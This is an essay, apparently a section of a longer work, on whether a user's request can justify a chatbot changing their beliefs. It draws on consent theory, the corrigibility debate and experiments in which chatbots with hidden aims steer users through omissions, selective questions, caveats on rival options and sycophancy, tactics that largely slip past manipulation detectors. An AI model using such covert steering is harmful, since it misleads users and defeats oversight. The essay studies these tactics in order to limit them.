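### Consenting to an answer before hearing it

Even a well-informed user can't know which belief they will end up with, because someone who already knew the answer would have little reason to ask. So it seems they can't consent to acquiring that belief.

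The usual reply is that users consent to a process. Patients agree to a biopsy without knowing what it will find, and their consent covers bad news as well as good. The user with the boiler likewise agrees to hear an honest comparison, whether it favors the heat pump or the boiler. Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that consent can be valid even when the person doesn't understand everything that ought to be disclosed to them.

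The reply works only if the description of the process is specific enough to rule something out. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers warned participants that some information might be inaccurate and did not hide that they would be talking to an AI, so the participants accepted some risk of being misled. A chatbot company could put the same warning in its terms of service, but few users would understand it as permission to argue for whatever the company liked.

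If users consent to an honest attempt at an answer, their consent covers honest mistakes but not lies. The scoring clauses don't make this distinction, because a false claim about running costs scores the same whether the chatbot misread a tariff or invented one. An exemption based on consent would therefore have to depend on how the system arrived at its answer, as well as on which beliefs changed.

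### Changes that outlast or undermine the consent

Some changes affect the values a person would use to decide whether to consent. The philosopher L. A. Paul writes about transformative experiences, such as becoming a parent, which can alter people's core preferences in ways they can't fully grasp beforehand. Conversations rarely do this, but a long series of them might lead to a religious conversion.

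In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob welcomes conspiracy theories only after exposure to them. His later approval can't serve as consent, because the exposure produced it. If Bob had asked to see the most convincing case for the theories, he would have consented in advance, but without knowing what it would be like to believe them.

Philosophers have defended this kind of consent in medicine. Some hold that a doctor who gives patients a fair opportunity to decide has done enough, even if the patients can't fully understand what will happen to them. Others hold that consent is valid if patients know that their understanding is poor and choose to go ahead anyway. Either defense would cover Bob if he knew that the material might convert him, but not a user who asks about a news story and, fifty answers later, has adopted a new worldview without knowing there was a risk of that.

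The Cambridge philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi argues that people have a right to discover for themselves who they will become through such choices. In comments published by the University of Cambridge, he accepts that giving factual information "when asked" can be justified, but objects to advising people as if one knew what the experience would be like for them. On this view, a chatbot asked "Should I have a child?" could describe the costs and what parents report, but should not tell the user that they would find it fulfilling. This is a sensible limit on the chatbot's confidence, but it seems too strict as a limit on consent, because people who ask a friend for advice about having children often want an opinion as well as facts.

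Users also can't decide to stop believing what an AI has already convinced them of, though they can end the conversation at any time. Consent can still be valid when the result can't be undone, as with surgery, because withdrawing consent normally affects only what happens next. But a patient with a scar can usually tell what the surgeon did, while someone who has acquired a false belief thinks it is true and so sees no reason to withdraw consent.

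The conspiracy study did not rely on advance consent alone. Everyone the AI had tried to persuade of a conspiracy went through a structured corrective debriefing before leaving. A chatbot could offer a weaker version of this by correcting an earlier answer when it finds a mistake, even if the user has not asked again. But a narrow exemption would penalize the correction as an unrequested change in belief. If consent covers the original answer, it can reasonably cover later corrections too, since someone who wants an honest answer would presumably want to know that it was wrong.

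### Users who ask in distress

Some people ask questions in circumstances that cast doubt on their consent. A man whose wife died last week might ask a chatbot whether he could have saved her, and he may not be in a state to weigh the answer. A woman who has consulted a chatbot about every decision for months might ask it whether to leave her partner, and she may find the answer hard to disregard. Both questions also have much higher stakes than one about heating, so they require firmer consent under the sliding standard from medicine, even though the consent in these cases is less secure.

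The chatbot may still be right to answer the widower's questions. Doctors may treat patients without consent in some circumstances, such as emergencies in which nobody can find out what the patient wants. Similarly, the widower might be better off with a careful answer than with none. But that justification rests on his welfare rather than his consent, and he would have the same claim to a careful answer if he had not managed to put the question into words.

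Reducing the exemption when consent is doubtful could therefore do harm. If the designer exempted only half of what follows from the heat-pump answer because the user seemed distressed, the honest reply's score would fall from 0.85 to −0.50, and silence would score higher. The honest reply breaks even when the designer exempts about 69% of the change. If the same rule applied to the widower's question, the chatbot would be most likely to say nothing to the users whose consent was most in doubt, including some who badly needed an answer.

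## The user's control of the inquiry as a ground

The other possible reason for the exemption is that the user directs the inquiry, by deciding what to ask next, objecting to an answer or closing the chat. The widower and the woman deciding whether to leave her partner can still do these things, even though they may not be in a state to give firm consent.

People normally give consent in advance, so a designer would look for it in the request and in what the user knew when making it. To establish that the user had control, the designer would have to look at the whole exchange, because control has to last throughout the conversation. The user's control can also be a reason to exempt a change the user never agreed to. For example, a user might ask what a heat pump costs to run, doubt the answer, ask where the tariff figures come from, and end up opposed to energy subsidies.

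### A process the person can steer

The AI alignment researcher Nora Ammann has developed this idea for changes in what people value. Ammann calls some of these changes legitimate, borrowing a term that political philosophers use for the procedures of institutions. Whether a change is legitimate depends on how it came about, not on whether the new value is good. The result is hard to judge because people whose values have changed will judge it by their new values, as Bob does once he has become a conspiracy theorist.

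Ammann compares three people who all end up loving jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert with a friend who adores the music. He suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts, and gradually comes to love jazz too. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and psychoactive drugs to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system starts showing them videos about it, and a few weeks later they are obsessed.

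Daniel's change seems largely legitimate and Elsa's largely illegitimate. Ammann thinks this is because Daniel determined the process himself and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it at any time. Finley's case falls in between. Nobody coerced them, but they never set out to learn about jazz, the company's commercial interests arguably shaped the recommendations, and recommendation platforms can be hard to stop using. Ammann offers self-determination as a starting point and accepts that it doesn't settle every case.

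Ammann allows that Elsa may have chosen her first contacts with the cult freely, but a free start does not make the whole process self-determined. Suppose she had begun by asking a recruiting chatbot what the group believed. The exemption's broadest clause would have set A, which records whether the user made a request, to 1. If A stayed at 1, everything the chatbot did to her afterwards would be exempt. An exemption based on control would have to reassess A at every turn and return it to 0 once she could no longer realistically disagree or leave.

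A reader of Ammann's account objected that some acceptable changes can't be interrupted, just as it may be dangerous to stop halfway across a hanging bridge. Someone might sensibly commit to a month of language immersion with no way out, for example. Ammann granted that the standard will sometimes rule out changes that would have been good. It would forbid pressing a button that magically made everyone peaceful, unless the button worked through a process that people could back out of. Ammann accepts this because giving up the standard seems to risk much worse.

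The user's control of the inquiry also gives a reason against refusing to answer, whereas consent shows at most that answering doesn't wrong the user. Ammann argues that obstructing legitimate change can itself be a wrong, because it interferes with people's freedom to shape their own lives. A chatbot that refused to discuss jazz with Daniel because he might come to like it would interfere with his freedom.

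But the records Daniel listened to were the same for everyone, whereas a chatbot composes each answer for the person asking. Because the system chooses what to put in the reply, it may keep a great deal of control even when the user chooses the questions.

### An honest adviser with a bias

Stuart Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018) raised this worry about a proposal by Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) described an AI that keeps people informed about its behavior, helps them correct its mistakes and leaves them in control. Such an AI might at first understand its user's wishes imperfectly, but it would know that the user wants it to understand them better. Christiano therefore expected many imperfect starting points to lead to acceptable outcomes. He called these starting points a "basin of attraction", like a bowl in which a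 ball rolls to the bottom wherever it is dropped.

Armstrong thought it would be fairly easy to list forbidden techniques, such as threats and slanted information, but pointless if the AI could convince anyone of anything in an hour's pleasant conversation. The problem remains even when the person asks for help forming a view. In one of his examples, a billionaire with vague ideas about charity asks his valet to teach him what makes a charity good. The valet could stress low administrative costs, appeal to his emotions or turn his attention to animals. Each approach fits the billionaire's half-formed values, but they would lead him to give to very different charities. Armstrong concluded that one has to compare where the person ends up with an idealized version of where they should end up, which requires an account of human values.

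Christiano replied in the comments that one could instead look at what the AI is trying to do. The user can ask, "What are you trying to achieve in this conversation?" If the AI says it wants the user to believe X, the user can object, and the AI will change course. If the AI lies about its aim, a few related questions are likely to expose a contradiction unless it has constructed an elaborate set of consistent lies. Christiano hoped that a series of such tests would separate AIs that accept correction from AIs working hard to deceive, with few unclear cases in between. But he conceded that nobody had yet defined the property precisely or knew how to train for it reliably.

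Wei Dai, another participant in these debates, answered with an example of an AI that passes the test. It tells Christiano that, on its best understanding of moral philosophy, he probably ought to value X, and offers to go through the main arguments for and against. The AI is sincere, but its understanding of philosophy gives too much weight to some kinds of argument, and its efforts to explain them clearly also make them very persuasive. The user can ask as many questions as they like, receive a truthful answer to each and still end up convinced of something false. Wei Dai added that X could also be a factual belief or a plan.

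This example is a bigger problem for user control than Armstrong's smooth talker. The user knows the AI's aim, agrees to the conversation, questions the arguments and can walk away. There is no lie for the questions to expose, because the AI already holds the mistaken belief that the user will adopt.

Wei Dai also asked which user has authority to correct the AI. If it is the original user, with the beliefs they held at the start, nothing pulls the AI back towards those beliefs once the user abandons them. If it is the current user, the AI can change the standard by which the user corrects it. Christiano chose the current user because the basin exists only in that case. He accepted that the basin can move, and said the goal was for the AI to influence the user's values in the way the user wants, so that people are no worse off than if they had reflected without it. They might still be worse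 off if AI is better at some kinds of thinking than others, a problem he thought separate work should address.

On the risk of ending up with a false belief, Christiano replied that people who have to settle a moral question quickly may get it wrong with or without help, and that an AI could at least be cautious about commitments that can't be undone. Wei Dai did not think it unrealistic to go further and ask for an AI as competent at philosophy as at science or persuasion. Small errors about how users want their values to develop could compound, and many users have only a vague idea of what they want, so the AI's own tendencies would determine the rest.

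By the end, Christiano accepted that making an AI correctable would not by itself prevent this kind of drift, or settle what it should do when users have no clear wishes about it. They still disagreed about how much that matters. Christiano thought it plausible that changes in work, schooling, family life and religion over the past few centuries had caused more unendorsed change in people's values than AI will. Wei Dai expected superintelligent AI to mediate nearly all human interaction, and so to have a much greater effect than earlier changes in communication.

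A request exemption could give authority to the user as they were at the start of the inquiry or as they are now, but neither option is perfect. If the original user has authority, someone who learns something important can't use it to decide what to ask next. If the current user has authority, each answer helps shape the person who authorizes the next one.

In the comments, Armstrong pointed out that truthful answers about an AI's aims can mislead. For example, an AI helping the billionaire with his will could accurately say that it was trying to help him write it. Rohin Shah thought the motive decides the matter. In his view, the AI fails the billionaire if it steers him towards administrative costs because they make charities easier for it to assess, but not if it does so because it has noticed that he is frugal. Shah added that the AI should ideally list the approaches that might convince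 the billionaire and ask which of them he would endorse. That would give the user some control over the method of persuasion as well as the topic, although the AI would still write the list.

Recent research suggests that Wei Dai's case is plausible. Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, describes an experiment in which AI summaries of historical events shifted readers' opinions even when the questions were neutral and the facts accurate. According to Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), the researchers attributed such shifts partly to latent bias in the models. A reader who checked every fact in such a summary would find no errors.

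People are also poor judges of how an AI has affected them. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues had 266 people each consider one of 50 controversial topics, most by debating a chatbot that began on the opposite side. The participants' opinions barely changed, while the chatbot's position moved substantially towards theirs. Participants could not accurately tell how much the chatbot had influenced them. The small change in their opinions is reassuring, but users who misjudge an AI's influence on them can't reliably choose when to resist it.

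### Where users' questions come from

Control over the questions protects users less if their questions already lean towards what they believe, even if the system is unbiased. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, tested whether chatbots make this worse. They asked 115 Americans to each research one of three disputed policies, such as forgiving student debt, and to make at least three queries. Some used a web search engine, and the others used a GPT-4 chatbot with or without links to its sources. All three systems drew on the same balanced collection of 47 documents per topic, and the researchers instructed the chatbot to stay neutral.

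Sharma and colleagues scored each person by subtracting the percentage of queries that went against their existing view from the percentage that favored it. Someone with three queries in favor and two against would score 20%. Web searchers averaged 1.46%, while chatbot users averaged 15.00% without links and 16.15% with them. People made only three or four queries each, so the imbalance among chatbot users was about half a query per person. The researchers suggest that people express their opinions more freely to a chatbot than in a search box because chatting resembles talking to another person.

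Despite the extra slant, attitudes did not change measurably, and the essays people wrote afterwards were equally one-sided whichever system they had used. But when everyone then read two new articles, one on each side, chatbot users favored the one they already agreed with by a wider margin than web searchers did. On a five-point scale, the gap in agreement was 1.79 points for chatbot users without links, 1.89 for those with links, and 0.80 for web searchers.

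In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues gave some people a chatbot biased towards their own view. Their confirmatory score rose to 42.9%, compared with 15.6% for people given a neutral chatbot. They did not rate their chatbot as significantly more biased than the other group rated the neutral one. Although they typed their own queries, a bias they had not noticed partly directed their inquiry. A chatbot biased against the user's view did not correct the imbalance, and the score was still 12.3%.

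People slant their searches without meaning to. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, report 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In one, people named a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about and wrote a search term to find out more. Those who already thought it healthy tended to write terms about its benefits, while those who thought it unhealthy tended to write terms about its risks (a correlation of 0.34). Only 8% said they wanted to confirm what they believed. On six topics that the researchers chose, including nuclear energy and crime, the correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.24. These correlations are modest, and the largest, 0.34, accounts for about 12% of the variation in search terms.

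The choice of terms had a larger effect on people's later beliefs. Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned some participants to read ChatGPT's reply to a query such as "nuclear energy is good" and others to read its reply to the opposite query. The two groups' beliefs about nuclear energy, gas prices and crime differed by about half a standard deviation, although the replies acknowledged the other side. In another study, students in the Netherlands searched Google for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then chose an energy drink to take home. The caffeinated drink was chosen by 52% of those who had searched for benefits and 36% of those who had searched for risks.

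Control would seem more protective if people noticed the slant and corrected it. But asking participants to do a second search did not weaken the link between their earlier and later beliefs. Prompting them, before they searched, to imagine how the opposite term would have affected them only roughly halved the slant's effect. Changing the answers worked better. A chatbot instructed to cover several perspectives led people to different conclusions about aging and mental ability than one instructed to give the most relevant answer, and people found both equally useful. This shows that broader answers can change people's beliefs, but not that the new beliefs were more accurate.

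GPT-4 and the version of ChatGPT in these studies are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated Sharma and colleagues' measurement with 2026 assistants. The closest newer study, *Learning by Chatting?* (Mittal, Blodgett and Liao, 2026), asked people to learn about nutrition for eight days using either ChatGPT or Google. ChatGPT users began with a narrow query in 33% of their diary entries and Google users in 4%. ChatGPT users described checking information seven times across 98 entries, while Google users did so 31 times across 140. Some ChatGPT users also felt less in control, and one complained of being unable to seek out their own sources. But only 14 of the 40 people assigned to ChatGPT and 21 of the 40 assigned to Google finished the study. A narrow query also isn't necessarily biased, since many people had asked for advice suited to their height, weight or diet.

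*Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) points to another way chat can narrow a search. In an experiment on finding live events, some people used filters, which show what is available. Others used only a chatbot, so they had to base their queries on what they already believed was available, and the results reflected those beliefs. The same thing happens when people test a hypothesis. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 504 people tried to discover the hidden rule in a puzzle. Of those who worked with an ordinary GPT chatbot, 5.9% found it, compared with 29.5% of those who saw randomly chosen examples.

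The wording of a question can also change the answer. In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, prompts that stated a belief and then asked whether it or its opposite was true. The models' answers shifted with the framing, even on some factual topics. So a user who mentions their own opinion may slant the reply.

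There is good evidence on the other side, however. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make decisions in 30 kinds of task, such as choosing investments or dividing money with a stranger. People first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the task with a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Even so, among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who chatted made choices that were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who did not. They also became slightly more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

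A conversation that favors the user's view can therefore still give them enough information to change their mind. But Conlon and Schwardmann gave everyone a full description of the task and checked that they understood it, so participants did not have to work out what to ask about, which is the step where Leung and Urminsky found the slant.

### What control protects

Control works best for users who know what they want to find out. In the live-events experiment, people looking for a particular artist, venue or team did as well with chat as with filters, while people browsing with no fixed aim valued their choices less when they used chat. The user who asks what a heat pump costs to run is more like the first group. If the chatbot turns to the merits of one installer, the user can see that it has changed the subject and steer it back.

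Knowing something about the topic also helps people resist slanted answers. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* reports that slanted information from an AI strongly affected attitudes to ranked-choice voting, a system in which voters rank the candidates. The effect was weaker among people who already knew of the system, perhaps because they had something to compare the answers with.

Omissions are much harder to correct. A user can dispute a tariff the chatbot quotes, but not one it leaves out, unless they already suspect it exists. Ammann imagines George, who asks an AI assistant what hobby to take up. If the assistant suggests only hobbies that suit his current values, George may never come across anything that would change them, even though he asked every question himself.

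To detect this, someone has to compare the user's conclusions with those people reach in another way. *DeliberationBench* (2026) makes this comparison using deliberative polls, in which ordinary citizens discuss an issue after receiving balanced information. The gap between political parties narrowed in the original polls but not after conversations with language models. The poll results don't depend on the user having asked the right questions, though they don't measure truth.

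A narrow exemption would discourage the broader answers that helped in Leung and Urminsky's studies. Suppose the user with the boiler asks, "Why do heat pumps cost so much to install?" If the reply covers only installation, their belief that a heat pump would be cheaper to run stays at 0.30. If it also covers running costs, that belief rises to 0.80. Either of the narrower clauses would then impose a penalty of 1.50, because the user didn't ask about running costs and those costs don't follow from the price of installation. The system would therefore score better with the first reply, which stays within the slant of the question.

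If control is the reason for the exemption, the exemption should cover some facts the user did not ask for, when those facts show them what else they could ask. The chatbot might mention that running costs differ from installation costs and let the user decide whether to ask about running costs. That would incur a smaller penalty than a full comparison, although a system that supplies the options, like one that suggests questions, gains some influence over what the user asks next.

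## How much of an answer a request covers

Even when a reply keeps to the question, the system has to choose which facts to include, what to put first, how sure to sound and whether to add anything the user didn't ask about. Armstrong used another errand for the billionaire's valet to show how much these choices can matter.

The billionaire is writing his will and has to divide his money among his grandnephews. He asks the valet to bring him the family photo albums while he decides. He won't have time to look at them all, so the valet can damage one grandnephew's chances just by putting unflattering pictures of that grandnephew on top. The valet would still have done what the billionaire asked, and every photo would be genuine.

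Suppose the albums contain 200 photos of this grandnephew, 150 cheerful and 50 sulky, and the billionaire looks at 20. A proportionate selection would contain 15 cheerful photos and 5 sulky ones. But the valet could pick 20 of either kind, and the billionaire's opinion of his grandnephew would depend on which kind the valet picked.

The clause that exempts whatever follows from the answer would exempt a low opinion of the grandnephew, because that opinion follows from 20 photos of him looking sulky. To prevent that, the designer would have to exempt only what follows from a fair selection.

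Armstrong suggests that the valet bring a representative selection of the photos. Better still, the valet could ask what criteria the billionaire wants to use and choose photos relevant to them. But the billionaire might say he cares only about kindness when the valet knows he also values flattery and would admit it if gently coaxed. Or he might be going senile and want to decide as he would have in his prime, but misremember what he was like then. In either case, the valet can't tell which selection is fair without deciding which version of the billionaire to serve.

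A question about heating bills needs much less of this, because there are accepted ways to compare running costs. A request may cover some parts of an answer more safely than others, so it makes sense to consider the parts separately.

### The fact and the reasons for it

The exemption should at least cover the fact the user asked for, since it would be pointless otherwise. A designer could exempt only that fact, much as US guidance for drug companies favors narrow answers to doctors' questions. This rule would be easy to apply and would leave the system little room to steer the user's beliefs.

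Even so, the exemption shouldn't cover changes of unlimited size. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.80 that a heat pump would be cheaper to run, but the chatbot leaves the user at 0.95. Asking whether it would be cheaper isn't a request to be made surer than the evidence allows. The designer could cap the exemption at 0.80, and the extra 0.15 would then add a penalty of 0.45. But someone has to work out what the evidence supports, which is feasible for tariffs and much harder for energy policy.

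The main argument for covering reasons as well is that they let the user check the answer. A user who sees the tariffs and the heat pump's assumed efficiency, rather than only a "yes", can redo the calculation and might notice that the chatbot used last year's gas price.

On the other hand, reasons change beliefs that the user didn't ask about. If the chatbot explains that a government scheme keeps electricity cheap, the user may view subsidies more favorably. The chatbot can also be selective about which reasons it gives, as the valet was with the photos. It could list three true reasons why a heat pump would be cheaper and omit the one reason to think it wouldn't be.

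A reasonable compromise is to cover the reasons that bear on the answer, including those that count against it. If the user's house is poorly insulated and this reduces the saving, the answer should include that fact, but not the merits of the subsidy scheme, which don't affect the bill.

### Warnings the user didn't ask for

A true answer can mislead someone who lacks another fact, as when the assistant in the pandemic example says only that the mall is open. Suppose the user asked only about running costs, but their radiators are too small for a heat pump and would cost thousands to replace. If the assistant answers honestly without mentioning the radiators, the user's agreement with replacing the boiler this year rises from 0.20 to 0.60. If it also warns them about the radiators, their agreement rises only to 0.30, and their belief that they would need new radiators rises from 0.10 to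 0.90.

The warning leaves the user's view of replacing the boiler closer to where it began, but it still incurs a large penalty under the clause that exempts what follows from the answer. The new belief about radiators adds 2.40 to the penalty. Under the same clause, the change in agreement with replacing the boiler is measured against a rise of 0.40, which the news about running costs would justify on its own. Agreement rises by only 0.10, and the shortfall adds another 0.90. The score drops from 0.85 to −2.45, so the system scores higher by leaving the warning out.

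If the designer counts the warning as part of the answer, both changes follow from the answer and the score returns to 0.85. This also fits the consent argument, since someone who asks about running costs to decide on a heat pump would presumably want to know about the radiators. Some users will already know, and a few would prefer not to, but an unneeded warning does little harm.

But warnings can also steer people effectively. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular eBook readers choose a book from a catalog of more than 5,000, after randomly marking a fifth of the books as sponsored. Among participants who used a search page that put sponsored books at the top, 22.4% chose one, which is close to chance. The figure was 26.8% when a chatbot listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, and 61.2%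 when the chatbot had instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored ones.

Salvi and colleagues then compared how the persuading chatbots described the sponsored books and the other books. Outright false claims were rare. The chatbots praised nearly every sponsored book, but this did not predict which conversations succeeded, perhaps because it hardly varied. The best predictor was how much more often the chatbot attached caveats and lukewarm language to the other books, and the next best was how little detail it gave about them. The researchers didn't assign these tactics at random, so they can't be sure that the caveats themselves changed people's choices. Still, a designer who exempted every warning would exempt the tactic most closely associated with successful steering.

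One way to limit this is to exempt only the warnings a user needs to avoid being misled by the answer, and to require the chatbot to apply the same standard to every option. If it mentions that one manufacturer's heat pump is noisy, it should mention a rival's noise too. An auditor could swap the two manufacturers' names and see whether the warnings changed. This wouldn't require equal numbers of warnings, because some dangers apply to only one option. For example, a faulty gas boiler, unlike a heat pump, can leak carbon monoxide.

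### Tone and detail

Every answer has some tone and some level of detail, so the designer can't simply exclude them from the exemption. But someone who asks for a fact hasn't obviously agreed to whatever tone would convince them most.

The experiment in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* separates the two. In it, 304 people in the United States rated how likely factual claims were to be true and how far they agreed with opinions, using a slider from 0 to 100 that they could not leave at 50. They then read an AI response and rated the same statement again. Some responses had more citations, facts and statistics than others. The responses also had three levels of confidence, with words such as "might" to lower it and "clearly" to raise it. Each participant saw all six combinations of detail and confidence.

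The researchers distinguished a belief switch, in which someone crossed to the other side of 50, from a belief shift, which is how far their conviction moved toward or away from the AI's position. Detailed, moderately confident responses produced the largest changes overall. Highly confident responses also produced shifts toward the AI's position, but fewer switches. A surprising number of people moved away from the AI's position, and often they had misread which side it was on. Moving away was more common when the AI sounded unsure.

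These results suggest that a penalized system may not reliably reduce its influence by sounding less sure. A moderate tone may change more minds than a very confident one, and a very tentative tone may reduce influence partly by confusing people. If the designer penalized every effect of tone, the system might learn to write answers that users misunderstand. However, the participants responded to statements the researchers had chosen, and people who ask their own questions might read the answers more carefully.

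It therefore seems better for a request to cover an answer's tone as long as the tone matches the evidence, and the cap on belief change would already enforce much of that condition. Detail is harder to judge, because a detailed answer is usually both more informative and more persuasive. The user can settle some of the question by asking for a one-line answer or a full explanation. When an answer compares several options, the designer can also check whether it treats them similarly. Salvi and colleagues' persuading chatbots wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one.

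### Recommendations from advisers with hidden aims

If a user asks only what a heat pump costs to run, a chatbot that adds "so you should buy one" has gone beyond the question, even if the user would have reached that conclusion alone. If the user asks "Should I buy one?", the recommendation is the answer, and penalizing it would rule out guidance many people want from AI.

But a recommendation also depends on how the adviser weighs cost, comfort and inconvenience, and the user often can't see those weights. Several experiments have examined what happens when people ask for advice from an adviser that has its own aim.

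In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary problems to solve with help from GPT-4o. The financial problems involved choosing a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication or an online clothes shop. The emotional ones concerned low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend or criticism at work. Each problem came with four options, one designed to be best and three designed to be harmful. One harmful tracker, for example, was cheap to buy but had subscription fees that would eventually exceed the user's budget.

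The participants rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns. A neutral agent had instructions to give unbiased help. A manipulative agent had hidden instructions to steer the user toward one of the harmful options. It would earn 100 points for succeeding, 50 for steering the user to another harmful option and none for the best option. A third agent had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics. The table shows how often participants switched to a harmful option or to the best one.

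| Change after the conversation | Neutral agent | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different financial figures, 35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the manipulative one, but the gap is still large. The list of tactics barely raised these rates. It may have made the agent's ulterior motive easier to notice, since 28.9% of the people who discussed financial problems with the third agent mentioned signs of one, compared with 13.2% for the second. At least three quarters of the participants in every group still found their agent helpful.

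The choices were hypothetical, and people might be more careful with their own money. More than a quarter of financial decisions moved to a harmful option after a conversation with the neutral agent, so an honest aim doesn't guarantee good advice.

The experiment by Shen and colleagues was closer to ordinary use, because participants chose a question they could imagine asking. In four of its six conditions, GPT-4o had a hidden aim, either harmful or prosocial, and either had information about the participant's background and personality or did not. In the other two it had no hidden aim. A harmful aim might be to encourage spending, and the matching prosocial aim was to point out cheaper options. Another harmful aim might be to encourage dependence on the chatbot, and the matching prosocial aim was to encourage the user to seek support from other people.

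On a 100-point scale, harmful aims moved beliefs in the intended direction by an average of 9.7 points without personal information and 10.4 points with it. Prosocial aims produced average changes of −2.8 and −0.4 points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Without a hidden aim, the average was 1.4 points. Shen and colleagues suggest that harmful aims had more room to change beliefs because people at first resisted the beliefs being promoted, while many already agreed with the prosocial ones.

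Individual changes varied widely around these averages, with a standard deviation of about 22 points both with and without a hidden aim, so many people's beliefs moved a long way even when the chatbot was not trying to steer them. As in the Reddit experiment, a penalty based only on the size of the change would miss most of the difference between the two kinds of chatbot. The ordinary chatbots' changes mostly canceled out, while chatbots with a harmful aim pushed many people the same way. A designer would be more likely to detect steering by comparing many users than by measuring how far one user's beliefs moved.

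The exemption should therefore cover a requested recommendation only when the system is trying to serve the user. Requiring the system to disclose any other aim would help with consent but might not prevent the steering. When Salvi and colleagues warned people that the chatbot would promote some books and labeled those books "Sponsored", 55.5% still chose one, a drop from 61.2% that was not statistically significant. Another difficulty is that the same words can be help or advertising, as *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) points out. Sensible advice to check reviews before buying, for example, might also promote a particular review site.

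An adviser can also steer a user through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a shopping assistant that asks about the one feature on which a sponsored product excels. The user answers truthfully, and the assistant recommends the product that best fits the answer, but it never asks about a feature the user values more. The paper tests this with synthetic data, so it shows that such steering is possible but not how often it would work on people. In the heat-pump case, a chatbot funded by an installer of very quiet models could ask how much the user minds noise and never mention price.

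The form of a request can make steering harder. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) studies chatbots instructed to favor sponsored products. A short request for a table cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47, averaged over ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. But the user would need to know to ask for a table, and the chatbot can still leave out a column.

### Whether to test the means of persuasion

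A designer could look at how an answer persuades instead of deciding which parts of it to cover. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a paper from Google DeepMind, distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion has transparent goals and gives people relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence that they can think over. Manipulation gets around their ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Under this definition, manipulation always does what the paper calls process harm, because it fails to respect the person's judgment. It also does outcome harm if it succeeds and leaves the person worse off.

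Limiting the exemption to rational persuasion would fit both possible justifications for it, the user's consent and the user's control over the inquiry. Someone who asks a question hasn't consented to manipulation, and can't direct an inquiry if the system is bypassing their judgment. Testing whether persuasion is rational would also catch some manipulation that measuring belief change would miss, such as a false deadline that persuades nobody.

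*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) illustrates the distinction with one AI that gives someone the facts for a good healthcare decision and another that uses fear to pressure them into a bad one. These cases are easy to judge because they differ in both means and outcome. It is harder to say how a test based on means should treat a frightening warning about a real carbon monoxide leak, or accurate facts selected to sell a bad product.

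DeepMind's evaluation suggests how much such a test might miss. Its nine studies covered public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave an initial view, then either talked to Gemini 3 Pro or read flip cards, both of which favored one side. In one group the model had a hidden goal and was told to use particular manipulative techniques. In another it had the hidden goal but was told not to deceive people or invent misinformation. Afterwards participants could act on their views, for example by signing a petition or investing their bonus.

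An AI judge searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the other version. But on policy, the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they strengthened people's beliefs, reversed them or led people to sign a petition. Both outperformed the flip cards.

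The version with instructions to manipulate strengthened beliefs more often in finance and reversed them more often in health. But individual cues did not consistently increase belief change. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, and disparaging other people or groups with more. These are correlations, and the model may have used fear when someone was already resisting.

The important group for an exemption is the one whose model had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive. More than 90% of that model's policy replies contained none of the eight cues, so a test based on those cues would have exempted most of them. The hidden goal violates the definition of rational persuasion, which requires transparent goals, but a detector that reads only the reply can't identify that goal. The eight cues also don't cover omissions. Sabour and colleagues' third agent likewise invented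 information in only 3.9% of its financial replies, so checking its facts would not have exposed most of its steering.

A means test can also make the opposite mistake and flag honest replies as manipulative. Even people find manipulative tactics hard to label. In a study by Shen and colleagues, two trained annotators named the tactic in each of 98 chatbot turns and agreed on 55% of them. If a detector often flagged honest replies and the designer withdrew the exemption from them, silence would again score better on average than answering. True warnings would probably be at greatest risk of being flagged, because a serious danger is often frightening.

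A means test is still worth having as a limit on the exemption, especially for lies and false urgency, which no user has asked for. But it needs a separate check on what was selected. The valet's 20 sulky photos contain no threats or false statements, so an inspector would have to see the rest of the albums to find anything wrong. For a chatbot, that means comparing the reply with the relevant facts it could have included. Armstrong suggests using adversarial AI agents to reveal hidden problems with an outcome, and one of them could search for facts the chatbot left out. This would work more reliably for heating bills than for a will, where the relevant facts depend on what the billionaire cares about.

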